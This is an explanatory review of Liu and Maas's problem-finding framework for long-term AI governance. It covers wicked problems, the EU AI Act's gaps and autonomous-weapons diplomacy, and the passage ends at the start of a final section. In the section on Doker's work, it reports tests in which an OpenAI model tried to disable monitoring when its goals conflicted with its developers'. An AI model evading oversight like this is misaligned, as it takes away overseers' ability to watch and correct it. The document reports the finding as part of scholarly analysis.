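# "Solving for X?": Liu and Maas's problem-finding framework for long-term AI governance

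## What the paper proposes and the ideas it builds on

AI governance is the work of steering how people build and use artificial intelligence, through means such as laws, treaties, technical standards and companies' own rules. It often starts from a problem someone has already stated. If a self-driving car injures a pedestrian, for example, lawyers can ask who should pay, and legislators can compare the possible answers. In *Solving for X?*, Liu and Maas (2021) argue that AI governance strategies have mostly centred on clusters of pre-defined problems, and that people should also look for problems that nobody has yet recognised or stated well. They call the usual work problem-solving and this search problem-finding.

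The article, by Hin-Yan Liu and Matthijs Maas, appeared in February 2021 in volume 126 of *Futures*, a journal of forecasting and long-range policy. In the abstract, Liu and Maas write that problem-solving may well be necessary but is insufficient for many of the "wicked problems" (a technical term, explained below) that AI creates or drives. They offer problem-finding as a complement. A regulator who thinks it urgent to settle who pays for the pedestrian's injuries can keep working on that question and still accept the whole thesis. Any disagreement would be over how much effort should go into looking for questions as well as answering them.

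Liu and Maas both came to the paper from the law faculty of the University of Copenhagen, which explains much of its outlook. Liu, an associate professor there, was the contact for the AI LeD Research Group, which studies how AI disrupts law. On its web page, *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption Research Group*, the group described a forthcoming article in *Futures* as a sketch of its "problem-finding orientation". It explained that its members do not regard the technology as a problem to solve, or even as a target for regulation, and are more interested in what happens to legal categories once AI is in use. For example, AI systems that optimise across a whole network can shift benefits and burdens between people in patterns that closely resemble discrimination but fall below the legal thresholds for proving it, so a lawyer who starts from the legal definition will find no case to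 bring. Members of the group also proposed moving the debate on military AI away from the concept of "autonomy", hoping that this would raise new questions.

Maas came to AI governance through reading about nuclear weapons. In *Matthijs Maas, Research Associate*, an interview with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, Maas recalls reading about near-accidents in Cold War nuclear forces, meeting Liu at a CSER conference in 2016 and then taking a doctorate at Copenhagen under Liu's supervision. Maas later joined CSER. The interview page describes a research interest in governance tools that technology may itself change, "for better or worse". So both Liu and Maas see law as a means of dealing with AI and as something AI may damage.

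### Problem-finding in the study of creativity

The term "problem-finding" has a longer history in the psychology of creativity. In *Encontrar problemas y creatividad* (1984), a Spanish translation of part of their 1976 book *The Creative Vision*, Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi adopt the Gestalt psychologist Max Wertheimer's distinction between problems that come to a person ready-made and problems that a person must discover. A pupil asked to find the area of a rectangle with sides A and B knows what the task is and will recognise a solution. When a problem must be discovered, nobody has set a task, and the person starts with only a sense that the situation is not as good as it should be. They describe creative work as turning a vague tension into a problem that someone can work on.

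Applied to governance, problem-finding means discovering or formulating problems that are not yet recognised or well posed, while problem-solving looks for remedies to problems already defined.

The evidence for the psychological idea comes mainly from one study of art students in Chicago in the 1960s. Keith Sawyer, who was a doctoral student of Csikszentmihalyi's, describes it in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*. Thirty-one students came one at a time to a studio that held 27 objects, among them a bunch of grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism. Each student chose some objects, arranged them on an empty table and drew them, while a researcher watched and took notes. The researchers measured problem-finding by how many objects a student handled, how closely the student explored them and how unusual the chosen ones were, and then by how far the drawing stayed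 open to change.

About half the students picked their objects quickly, sketched an outline and spent the rest of the session finishing it. The others turned objects over, rearranged them, erased and began again, some for as long as 50 minutes. Expert judges rated the second group's drawings as more original. According to Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi, students who settled on a problem soon after starting drew less original pictures than those who kept it open, and the timing of this decision was the part of the process most strongly linked to artistic success among the students.

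Five years after graduation, the researchers traced 27 of the students and asked about gallery shows, dealers, sales and museum purchases. The problem-finders had done far better. Of the 11 students who had shown the least problem-finding, eight had left art altogether. *Expertise in Musical Improvisation and Creativity* reports from the same research that scores for divergent thinking (roughly, the ability to produce many different ideas) did not correlate with later success as an artist. So the study seems to have measured something other than general fluency with ideas.

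The accounts differ on some details. In an extract from an earlier book by Sawyer, which appears in HKU's *Problem finding in art*, the researchers traced all 31 students and had told them to take as much time as they liked, whereas in the newer account each student had one hour. The extract also says that about half of the students had stopped making art, which makes eight out of 11 less dramatic than it first sounds. If two or three of those eight had kept painting, the group would have looked much like the class as a whole. A 1985 replication mentioned in the same extract supports the finding somewhat, since a problem-finding style predicted more original compositions among middle-school writers. But the original result is still a correlation in a small sample, and students who already had more talent or commitment may have explored more.

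Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi themselves thought their model might extend to social and political problems. They contrasted the bureaucratic official, who works on problems others have identified, with the innovative statesman, who notices problems no one has formulated. They also raised the obvious objection that the world has enough problems without anyone going out to find more. They answered that the world has plenty of unease and conflict, but much of it does not come in a form anyone can solve or even usefully think about. This fits AI governance rather well, because plenty of people are worried about AI, but a worry has to be turned into a question before a legislature can take it up.

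The experiment shows that an observer can distinguish formulating a problem from solving one, and it suggests that settling on a formulation early reduces originality. It does not show that governance needs originality. The students in the studio worked alone, answered to nobody and risked only a spoiled drawing, whereas a government has to reach a formulation that rival parties can accept, and people may be harmed while it keeps the question open. Even in the studio, the students who explored longest had to rush to finish. The study also offers no way to identify good problem-finders for public office. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi doubted that a general test of the ability was feasible, since finding problems seems to depend on deep knowledge of a particular field.

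The art-student study does not appear in the abstract or keywords of *Solving for X?*, and the abstract does not show whether Liu and Maas took the term from this research. The study is best treated as background to their vocabulary. Their argument must depend on the nature of the problems AI brings, which they describe using a concept from urban planning.

### Wicked problems

Horst Rittel, a professor of architecture at Berkeley, introduced the phrase "wicked problem" in a seminar in the late 1960s, and in 1973 Rittel and a colleague, Melvin Webber, gave it the form that most people now cite. Ruhl and Salzman (2020), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a law symposium on the subject, set out the circumstances. Planners and engineers had earned their standing on "tame" problems. They had paved streets, laid sewers and helped bring dreaded diseases under control, and almost everyone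 had agreed that these were things worth doing. By the 1970s their clients were protesting. The problems that remained lay in networks of causes where a remedy at one point made trouble at another, and the public no longer agreed on what would count as an improvement. Rittel and Webber listed ten features of such problems:

1. No one can give a definitive statement of the problem.
2. Work on it has no natural stopping point.
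3. Solutions are good or bad, not true or false.
4. No test, immediate or final, settles whether a solution has worked.
5. Every attempt counts, because planners cannot learn by trial and error.
6. No one can list all the possible solutions, or all the permissible steps towards them.
7. Each wicked problem is essentially unique.
8. Each may be a symptom of some other problem.
9. People can explain the problem in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy.
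10. The planner has no right to be wrong.

Climate change is a standard example. A minister who thinks the trouble is that polluters pay nothing for the carbon they emit will want a tax. Another who thinks clean energy is still too expensive will want to fund research, and a third who blames the way cities make people drive will want to rebuild the cities. All three are explaining the same rise in temperature, and each explanation largely determines the policy (the ninth feature). They also can't find the best policy by trial and error, because they have only one planet to test it on (the fifth). Kelly Levin and colleagues later called climate change a "super wicked" problem, as Ruhl and Salzman recount, and added four more features: time is running out, the people causing the problem are also trying to solve it, central authority is weak or missing, and people irrationally put off their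 response.

The first and ninth features connect this idea most closely with problem-finding. If a problem has no definitive statement, and the choice of explanation determines the remedy, then whoever formulates the problem has already done much of the governing. A body that accepts problems as others have formulated them leaves that part of the work to them, perhaps without noticing. The second feature resembles something Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi saw in the studio, where the more creative artists were unsure whether a drawing was finished even after they had stopped. On this view, a government cannot complete problem-finding as a preliminary stage and then move on.

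Some criticisms of the concept bear on Liu and Maas's use of it. Guy Peters, whom Ruhl and Salzman discuss, complains that calling policy problems wicked has become an academic fad, when very few meet the full definition. It would be hard to show that any given AI issue has all ten features, and some issues plainly lack several. For example, a regulator can test a hiring program for a specified kind of error, correct it and test it again. John Alford and Brian Head developed a graded version of the idea that is easier to defend. They place problems on a scale by their complexity and by how hard it is to get the people involved to cooperate. Liu and Maas need only this graded version, since they call "many" AI problems wicked, not all, and keep a place for ordinary problem-solving.

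Rittel and Webber admitted that they had no theory that could dispel wickedness. As a diagnosis, their list gives a reason to think that problem-solving alone will sometimes fail, however skilled the people doing it, but it is not evidence that problem-finding works.

### Deep uncertainty

Long-term strategy also faces deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. The term comes from decision analysis and does not appear in Liu and Maas's abstract, but it describes the position of anyone planning decades ahead for a technology that is still changing.

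None of the three is missing when an insurer covers a $200,000 house against fire. The insurer knows from long records that about one such house in a thousand burns down in a year, so the expected loss is 0.001 × $200,000, or $200, and a premium somewhat above that will cover it. The insurer does not know whether this particular house will burn, but it knows the odds, so this is a case of risk. More generally, the expected value of an action *a* is the sum, over all its possible outcomes *o*, of *p*(*o* | *a*) × *v*(*o*), where *p*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action and *v*(*o*) is its value.

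Deep uncertainty can affect each part of that sum. The parties may be unable to list the outcomes or say how the action would cause them. They may have a list but no agreed probabilities. Or they may agree on both and still disagree about the values, as when one side thinks a gain in security is worth a loss of privacy and the other does not. Better data can help with probabilities, but it will not settle a dispute over values, and it is of limited use when nobody has thought of the decisive outcome.

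The last of these cases connects the term to problem-finding. Deep uncertainty overlaps with wickedness, especially where people disagree about ends, but wickedness is a property of a problem, while deep uncertainty describes what decision-makers know and agree on. A problem can be easy to state and still leave them deeply uncertain. Whether an asteroid on a known course will hit the Earth is a risk with calculable odds, but nobody knows how a society would behave in the ten years before impact.

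### The course of the argument

Liu and Maas first survey the policy problems that AI creates and give five reasons why problem-solving approaches to them fall short. They then argue that creative research into what the problems are is scientifically warranted and will be critical to making governance strategies that remain effective and resilient over the long term.

The framework has four levels. Level 0, business-as-usual, and Level 1, governance puzzle-solving, are problem-solving, while Level 2, governance disruptor-finding, and Level 3, charting macrostrategic trajectories, are problem-finding. Level 3 concerns the long-run paths of whole societies. Liu and Maas apply the framework to current debates about AI throughout, and close with its shortcomings and implications. These include how work at a level can go wrong or become locked into a path, how the levels complement one another,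 and the "Governance Goldilocks Zone", their term for the boundary conditions within which an issue can be governed. They also suggest that the framework could be used in other policy fields.

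## Why solving pre-defined problems may not be enough

In their abstract, Liu and Maas mention five reasons why problem-solving governance fails or falls short, but do not list them. They argue more generally that AI governance mostly deals with pre-defined problems, and that many of the problems AI creates or drives are wicked. They seem to infer that problem-solving is not enough because people who start from a settled statement of a wicked problem will miss part of it, however good their solution is.

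The claim covers old problems that AI makes worse as well as new ones. Suppose a bank's lending program charges more in districts that past housing policy left poor. A regulator whose job is to check whether the program predicts defaults accurately may find no fault in it, even after years of testing. The residents would still pay more to borrow, and the districts would stay poor.

It is hard to say how much AI governance concentrates on pre-defined problems. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, reviewed the literature up to January 2023 for Eric and Wendy Schmidt's AI2050 programme. They report that work on AI governance had focused on individual problems and on laying foundations for the field through research agendas and advocacy. The work on individual problems fits Liu and Maas's description, but the research agendas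 fit it less well, because drafting one partly means deciding what the problems are. Leech and colleagues also quote Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI, who says that many of the smartest people in AI policy circulate their work privately and that mostly the "PR-friendly stuff" gets published. If Clark is right, we can't learn from a survey of publications how people in the field divide their time.

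### Whether AI's problems are wicked

Leech and colleagues doubt the other premise. The ten problems they review range from making AI systems more capable to working out what it means to be human in the age of AI. Because calling these problems "hard" might suggest that nobody can solve them, they ask whether the problems are wicked, and mostly answer no.

Liu and Maas begin by arguing that to make progress on a wicked problem, people have to separate the parts that depend on facts from the parts that depend on values. A problem that is largely about facts should have a near-optimal solution, provided that people agree on a loss function, a formula that scores how bad each outcome would be.

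Suppose, for example, that a program estimates the probability *p* that a scan shows a tumour, and a hospital has to decide when to call the patient back. If everyone agrees that missing a tumour is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should call the patient back when 50*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. If they think it is only 10 times as bad, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%. Once they agree on the ratio, the rest is arithmetic and testing, but until then they can't settle the threshold by estimating *p* more accurately.

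To Leech and colleagues, two of the ten problems seem mostly factual: overcoming the scientific limits of current AI, and using AI to make great practical contributions. Researchers agree on criteria for whether a system has overcome a limitation, and they can run the system to find out. Wicked problems have no such agreed criteria and can't be tested in this way. Leech and colleagues conclude that "suitably realistic and precise versions" of the hard problems are not wicked, and that there is hope of at least partial solutions.

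They concede a good deal, though, by calling five of the ten "better candidates" for wickedness: aligning AI systems with human goals, ensuring that everyone can participate, deploying AI responsibly, handling geopolitical disruption, and governing the technology. Work on these problems is never finished, and people can judge a proposed solution only against somebody's values. For example, people who prefer democracy would see a technology that helps informed voters control their government as progress, but a ruling elite that wants to use AI surveillance to escape accountability would have a very different idea of a breakthrough. So half the list, including governance itself, may still be wicked, and Liu and Maas's argument needs little more than that.

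Liu and Maas could also ask who should produce the realistic and precise versions. Turning a vague worry into a problem that someone can work on is what Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi meant by problem-finding. The original list of ten came from Eric Schmidt and the technologist James Manyika, so the reviewers started with problems that other people had defined. Making a problem precise can also leave out the part that mattered. One of the ten problems is getting institutions to adapt quickly enough to keep up with AI. A precise version might require every large government agency to employ a team of AI specialists by 2030. Anyone could check whether an agency had done this, but the agency could still learn about each new system a year too late.

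This answer considerably weakens the complaint that people in AI governance concentrate on problem-solving, because if every effort to make a problem precise counts as problem-finding, most of them already do some of it. Liu and Maas would do better to say that people stop problem-finding too early. They would then disagree with Leech and colleagues mainly about whether a problem needs to be re-examined once it has been made precise. Even here their views are close, because Leech and colleagues suggest that regulation and standards may have limited effect without research into risks outside the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people in politics take seriously.

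Doker (2025) makes a much stronger claim about one part of the subject, arguing in *The Wicked Nature of AGI* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has all ten features of a wicked problem. AGI is AI that would match or surpass human abilities across many domains. Doker writes that nobody had yet applied the theory of wicked problems to AGI, although Leech and colleagues had asked a year earlier whether developing general capabilities was a wicked problem.

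Doker is most convincing on how the choice of explanation determines the remedy. People who see AGI as an engineering problem look to better algorithms and more computing power. Those who see it as an ethical problem want to align it with human values, and those who see it as a political problem worry about who will control it. Even people who agree on alignment have to decide whose values to use. Doker cites the Moral Machine experiment, in which MIT researchers asked people around the world about ethical dilemmas that self-driving cars might face. How strongly people preferred to save the young over the old varied greatly by region.

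Some of the other matches are looser. By "no stopping rule", Rittel and Webber meant that planners working on a wicked problem never reach a point where the work is finished. Doker applies this to the technology, which may keep improving without a natural end and may resist being shut down. Doker cites tests of OpenAI's o1 model by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. When the testers told the model to achieve a goal at all costs and its goals conflicted with those of its developers, it tried to disable monitoring in 5% of cases. That is worrying, but it is a fairly well-defined problem. Researchers can count how often a model tries to escape oversight, change the training and count again, which is the kind of progress Leech and colleagues have in mind.

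Doker also describes the EU's AI Act as a decision with no second chance, because it does not mention AGI and other countries may copy the omission. A bill that reached the Turkish parliament in June 2024, for example, drew heavily on the Act. But legislatures can amend their laws, and the EU expects to amend this one. The irreversible event would be AGI arriving before the law covers it. Doker makes this point too, citing the legal scholar Tobias Mahler, who warns that once developers deploy AGI without specific rules, the chance to shape its introduction will be gone.

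Doker and Leech et al. can both be largely right, because they mostly discuss different tasks. A laboratory could have an excellent test for general intelligence, and a parliament could read the results and still not know what to do. If governing AI is a more wicked problem than building it, that fits Liu and Maas's argument, which is about governance.

Doker's recommendation is also close to theirs. Doker argues that regulators should engage in continuous "seeking", revising their rules as new sides of the problem appear, and should accept imperfect measures in the meantime, since waiting for a complete framework would guarantee failure. This somewhat eases the worry that people will come to harm while officials keep a question open. But, as Doker partly acknowledges, the law needs clear definitions to settle who has which rights and duties, and companies will struggle to obey rules that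 change whenever officials rethink the problem.

### Whether to solve the easier problem first

Someone could accept that AI raises wicked problems and still think governments should work mostly on problems that aren't wicked. Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2023) give reasons for this view in *Discerning Between the “easy” and “Hard” Problems of AI Governance*. Their "easy" problem is how to bring the ways organisations design, develop and use AI into line with laws, values and norms. Their "hard" problem is how AI, as a general-purpose technology, affects organisations and whole societies. They do not think anyone can resolve the hard problem, and describe it as a continuing effort to make sense of social and technical change, in which a partial solution may raise unforeseen issues.

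The case for the easy problem is that organisations can solve it provisionally, by setting up ways to govern their data and algorithms and by dealing with bias, harm and lack of transparency. On this view, doing so also helps with the hard problem, because responsible practice inside organisations creates "virtuous rather than vicious cycles". A government with limited staff and money would therefore make progress on both problems through the same work.

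Minkkinen and Mäntymäki reached this view by combining existing theories, so the virtuous cycle is a plausible hypothesis that they did not measure. Suppose a law makes employers keep records of every decision their hiring software makes, so that inspectors can check for bias against women. Five years later, a researcher goes through the records and notices that the software also rejects nearly everyone who has ever taken a career break. No one had thought to look for this problem, and no one could have found it without the records kept to solve the first one.

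Still, the organisations in this account conform to existing laws and norms. If those norms overlook a harm, full compliance will not reveal it. For example, a company could pass every audit and still produce the near-discrimination that the Copenhagen group described. Compliance may even make the omission harder to correct. Once companies have hired staff, bought software and paid auditors to deal with bias as the law defines it, they have a reason to resist a new definition. The researcher with the hiring records also had to look for a pattern that the law did not mention, and someone has to fund that work.

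Liu and Maas can therefore accept both of Minkkinen and Mäntymäki's steps and reject only the claim that the easy problem should take nearly all the effort. Minkkinen and Mäntymäki do not quite make that claim, since they warn societies not to lose track of the hard problem. How to divide the effort depends partly on how well existing law defines the problems organisations have to solve.

### How well the EU AI Act defines its problem

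The EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, is a useful example because many organisations now have to comply with it. Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, ask whether it gives regulators a workable definition of the problem. They draw on public policy scholars who argue that policies fail more often because officials defined the problem badly than because they chose the wrong goals or instruments. In this account, officials begin with "problem sensing", an early and incomplete impression of what is wrong, and then need "problem structuring" to break the problem into parts they can act on.

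Tomić and Štimac built a framework of such parts for AI. They reviewed more than twenty position papers, policy briefs and media reports, drew on their own experience in the field, and interviewed five people, including a corporate lawyer and an IT expert who had helped prepare the Act. They then compared the framework with the text of the Act, article by article.

The Act defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Tomić and Štimac call this a conceptual definition. Regulators can use it to determine which products fall under their authority, but not what to examine. The Act also sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, from unacceptable to minimal, so biased data in an ordinary consumer product may escape attention if the product is in a low tier. Lawmakers had to add "general-purpose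 models" late in the process, which Tomić and Štimac take as a sign that the scheme is based on features of AI that keep changing.

They compare this to defining an octopus by its changeable colour instead of its number of hearts. They think three parts of an AI system never change: the decision model (the algorithm and the rule for acting on its output), the data, and the interface through which people use it. In the tumour example, the decision model includes the program that estimates *p* and the 2% threshold, so a regulator would have to examine both. They identify nine issues within the three components and find that the Act covers each one only partly.

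| Component | Issue | What the Act covers | What Tomić and Štimac find missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model | Suitability and bias of the statistical model | Checks for bias in the data | Checks for bias in the trained model |
| Decision model | Decision rules and human oversight | Human oversight and monitoring | A duty to make decision rules ethical |
| Decision model | Quality of training data | Representative data | Standards for judging whether data are representative |
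| Data | Handling of training data | Safeguards for using sensitive data to correct bias | Detail on anonymisation, encryption and audits |
| Data | Privacy and security in use | Protection against unauthorised access | Users' consent to and control over the use of their data |
| Data | Transfer and sharing | Sharing between countries | Ways for users to take their data to another provider |
| Interface | Design | A ban on manipulative practices | Full guidance for lower-risk systems |
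| Interface | Accessibility | Clear instructions for high-risk systems | Binding standards, for example for disabled users |
| Interface | Vulnerable people | A ban on exploiting their vulnerabilities | Tailored consent rules and means of redress |

Anyone can check the left side of this comparison against the law, but the right side depends on accepting the framework. Some of the gaps are also smaller than they look because other laws partly fill them. For instance, the EU's data protection law already gives people rights over their personal data, although Tomić and Štimac find it unclear how those rights apply to a system that keeps learning after its release.

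They offer two explanations for the Act's weak definition, and the difference between them matters for Liu and Maas. One is that lawmakers have a limited understanding of a technical field that keeps changing. Leech and colleagues describe a related difficulty, the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators who want to prevent harm have to write rules before anyone can fully understand what a new technology will do. Maas had similarly argued in a doctoral dissertation submitted in September 2020, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, that as AI changes, it puts constant pressure on earlier treaties and norms and makes it unclear when and why new ones are needed.

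The other explanation is that the EU works by consensus among member states and many other interested parties, who often find it easier to agree on abstract wording than on anything specific. Research into what the problems are can help with lack of knowledge, but it does much less to help the parties agree on specifics. Ministers might understand a problem perfectly and still adopt a vague definition because it is the only one they will all sign. If vague definitions come mostly from bargaining, Liu and Maas's remedy will also need some change in how governments negotiate.

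Tomić and Štimac also partly disagree with Liu and Maas about the remedy. They think regulators can have a lasting, structured definition of AI if it rests on the parts that do not change. Their list of nine issues would probably improve the Act, but it consists of things to check in a product, and they chose the issues by asking where AI might threaten values that EU law or standard theories of regulation already recognise. Suppose two shops use pricing programs, each with a sound decision model, lawful data and a clear interface. The programs learn from each other's prices, and both shops end up charging more, though neither owner intended it. An inspector could check each program for all nine issues and find nothing wrong, because the harm comes from how the two programs interact. Tomić and Štimac acknowledge that their list may be incomplete, and they describe policymakers as returning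 to the definition of a problem when they discover the limits of their first attempt.

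## The four levels of governance and how they interact

Liu and Maas name the four levels in their abstract but don't define them. The names are fairly informative, though. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, which Liu, Maas and colleagues published in 2020, gives a detailed model of how AI can disrupt the law, which is the kind of thing people would look for at Level 2.

Autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight, raise a different question at each level. The table is an illustration, and only the names of the levels come from Liu and Maas.

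| Level | Question about autonomous weapons | What people at this level take for granted | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, business-as-usual | Does the existing law of war cover them? | The law's categories fit the technology | Legal opinions and approvals |
| 1, governance puzzle-solving | Who is responsible when one kills unlawfully? | Someone has stated the problem correctly | New rules and treaties |
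| 2, governance disruptor-finding | Does military AI make international law harder to make or enforce? | People can spot damage to governance early enough to act | Newly identified weaknesses in governance |
| 3, charting macrostrategic trajectories | Which long-run military and political paths should societies avoid? | Choices made now affect the distant future in ways people can partly foresee | Accounts of paths to avoid and goals to share |

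### Level 0: applying existing law

An army wants to buy a drone that recognises tanks by their shape and heat and attacks them without human approval. At Level 0, a military lawyer checks it against the existing law of war, so no new treaty is needed. That law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and forbids attacks likely to harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. If the drone sometimes mistakes a bus for a tank in trials, the lawyer might approve it for open desert and forbid it in towns.

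This is often enough. Liu and colleagues accept that legal systems can absorb moderate shocks through gradual change, and they cite scholars who expect existing law to be able to handle AI. The approach fails when the law's drafters had something quite different in mind. For example, early treaties on naval warfare required warships to warn civilian vessels before firing and to rescue the survivors. As the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has discussed, the drafters were thinking of surface ships with room to spare. A lawyer could have said correctly that the text also covered submarines, but a submarine has almost no spare room and loses its best protection when it surfaces to issue a warning.

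Lawyers can also answer the legal question correctly and still miss a larger problem. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that the machines could follow the rules protecting civilians better than people do. Liu and colleagues point out that if this is true, objections based on the law of war lose their force, and using the weapons may even seem like a moral duty. Lawyers might then correctly approve each drone without anyone considering how 100,000 of them would change the way states go to war.

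### Level 1: closing a known gap

Now the drone destroys an ambulance. The commander had sent it to an area where scouts had reported tanks, the programmers' code had passed its tests, and the manufacturer had delivered what the army ordered. Courts usually assign blame by tracing a harm to someone's fault, which is hard when a machine has picked its own target. Liu and colleagues describe AI systems as falling somewhere between agents and objects. Unlike a rifle, the drone has some discretion, but a court can't imprison it.

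At Level 1, people accept that the law has a gap and try to close it. They might make commanders answerable for every attack, or make the state pay compensation whether or not anyone was at fault. No-fault compensation would help the victims' families but leave nobody to punish, which is a puzzle lawyers can make progress on.

They can also solve it in a way that achieves very little. A treaty might require a person to approve every attack. If the software proposes 200 targets an hour, the person on duty has 18 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. The army would be obeying the treaty even though the software was, in effect, choosing the targets.

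Another danger is that people in each field solve the same problem separately. Self-driving cars raise much the same questions about responsibility as autonomous weapons do, and Liu and colleagues compare the usual response to a game of whack-a-mole. They list five faults of this piecemeal approach. For example, officials attend to whatever is getting publicity, and they treat a problem as solved once they have dealt with its latest symptom. It is unclear whether these five faults are the five reasons Liu and Maas mention in the later abstract.

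Their main example is deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings made with AI. In 2019 Virginia banned their use in pornography made without the subject's consent, and California and China soon passed bans of their own. Researchers built detectors that looked for errors in blinking and teeth, but within a few months newer techniques had corrected both flaws. Liu and colleagues suspect that the deeper harm is to public trust. Once people know that fakes exist, they may stop trusting genuine recordings, and a politician caught on tape can call the tape a fake. A good detector would help with that too, but only if the public believed its results.

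Current diplomacy on autonomous weapons is mostly at Level 1. In November 2026, as The News International reported in *'Killer robots'* (2026), the 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and pledged to hold further talks and develop new rules within two years. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

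The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) is fairly hopeful about this result, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the effort to set rules as having "run aground". On either account, the states are looking for rules to fit a defined class of weapons, which is puzzle-solving. Some of them may still privately think that existing law is enough (a Level 0 view), and a delegate may well worry about the distant future of war, but neither is the purpose of the talks.

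### Level 2: finding what could upset governance

People working at Level 2 ask whether AI could damage the means of governing it. Liu and colleagues divide this disruption into two stages.

The first stage is the "disruptive moment", when people in the legal system see that a technology has created a problem which existing rules handle badly. To explain how this comes about, they borrow the term "affordance" from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for whatever an environment allows an animal to do. A technology can give people new things to do, but something may still stand in the way. Adapting a scheme by the psychologist Vlad Glăveanu, Liu and colleagues distinguish three obstacles:

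- **Nobody has the means.** Many rulers have wanted to watch their whole population, but this was impractical until they had cheap sensors and AI to analyse the data.
- **Nobody has noticed the possibility.** A program may contain a security flaw for years before anyone finds it.
- **People know they could do it, but norms hold them back.** In 2019 two American writers proposed connecting AI to the country's nuclear forces, because the time available to respond to an attack was shrinking. Serious concerns about the idea stood in the way.

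Removing each obstacle can cause a separate disruptive moment. One invention may therefore disrupt the law several times, years apart, and lawyers may not connect the later disruptions with the invention.

States have sometimes acted early, banning exploding bullets and blinding lasers in anticipation of their use. But international lawyers also proposed a "Centre of the Earth Treaty" in the 1960s and worked on rules for controlling the weather in the 1970s. Liu and colleagues suggest that preparing for a range of plausible shocks may be prudent, but warn that a treaty built around a fixed list of them can make the law more rigid when something else happens. Looking for disruptors also clearly produces false alarms, which take up the time of people who could have been closing a known gap.

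The second stage is the response, which can take three forms. In legal *development*, lawmakers adapt the law. They may do so because no rule exists, it is unclear how a rule applies, a rule covers too much or too little, or a rule no longer serves its purpose. For instance, the rules on prisoners of war would serve little purpose if machines largely replaced soldiers.

In legal *displacement*, officials use the technology to get results they once got through law. At the mild end, cameras and facial recognition identify speeding drivers and a computer issues the fines. At the other end, officials shape the surroundings so that people cannot break the rule or do not notice that they could. An army might program its drones never to fire at a hospital on their map. Patients would probably be safer, but their protection would depend on whoever updates the map.

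Legal *destruction* also has a milder and a more severe form. In "erosion", a law clearly needs to change but lawmakers can't change it effectively, so it becomes less effective against the problem. In "decline", which Liu and colleagues consider rarer and more speculative, a technology helps people evade or defy the law in general. One small example is a printed patch that stops surveillance software from recognising the person wearing it.

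These responses can overlap. Drones, for example, have created a need for new rules on privacy and no-fly zones, given the police a new means of surveillance and helped gangs smuggle drugs. Lawmakers may also do nothing, because of neglect, lobbying or deadlock. If the disruption is real, Liu and colleagues expect the strain to grow until it causes another disruptive moment or the law starts to erode. Even successful reforms can make the law less coherent and less able to withstand the next shock, because they fix each field separately.

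Cyber-weapons are the closest precedent for judging whether military AI could undermine international law. Liu and colleagues cite arguments that traditional arms control will not work for these weapons because it is hard to identify attackers and monitor compliance. Autonomy in weapons could present a similar difficulty, which someone who asks only what a ban should say could easily miss. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a remotely piloted drone and one that picks its own targets may be the same aircraft running different code. A state could sign a ban on autonomous weapons, pass every inspection and install the autonomous targeting code on the first day of a war. Its rivals would know this and have less reason to comply themselves.

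The talks in Geneva are weaker evidence of disruption than they might seem. Liu and colleagues note that a technology can be hard to regulate when it empowers some parties much more than others, and the states reluctant to accept a binding agreement include those that have the weapons. But powerful states resisted limits on their arsenals long before AI, so the deadlock does not show that AI has made treaties harder to reach. Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that such gridlock is a political problem and not a disruption of law, and they answer that the failure can still damage the law's standing, whatever caused it. That seems right, but it means that a Level 2 researcher has to separate the problems AI adds from those that already existed.

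Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not show which conditions lead to which response, and that they would need more detail to recognise a disruptive moment while it is happening. The model is useful as a list of places to look, but a researcher would still have to find out whether anything is there.

### Level 3: charting long-run paths

"Macrostrategic" refers to strategy for whole societies over decades or longer. In the paper's abstract, Liu and Maas write about societal trajectories to avert and joint visions that global communities could rally around. They call the trajectories "path-dependent", meaning that early choices narrow later ones.

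One path to avoid might begin when a country deploys weapons that respond to an attack within seconds. Human commanders in a neighbouring country cannot react that fast, so that country automates its own defences. Each side then speeds up to match the other. After 30 years, neither can put people back in charge without making itself vulnerable, and a faulty sensor could start a war before any minister heard about it. All this could happen without anyone breaking a treaty, even if the rules on responsibility were excellent throughout.

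Another path concerns domestic politics. Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse, and that possibility is a check on tyranny that few constitutions mention. A ruler with enough armed machines could largely avoid it. A legislature that took this path seriously might limit domestic use of the weapons even if they were perfectly accurate. It might also adopt a positive goal, such as keeping the decision to start a war in human hands, even at some military disadvantage.

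This work has an obvious weakness, since nobody can test it for decades. A story about the future can also seem more likely than it is, because each step follows naturally from the one before. If a path has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following the last, the whole path has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. That is high enough to matter if the path ends in catastrophe, but too low to justify ignoring the other paths. The search for a shared vision has a different weakness, because some people may present their own preferences as humanity's.

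### How the levels interact

Liu and Maas end with four reflections on the framework. The abstract also mentions these only briefly, and each is easier to understand with an example.

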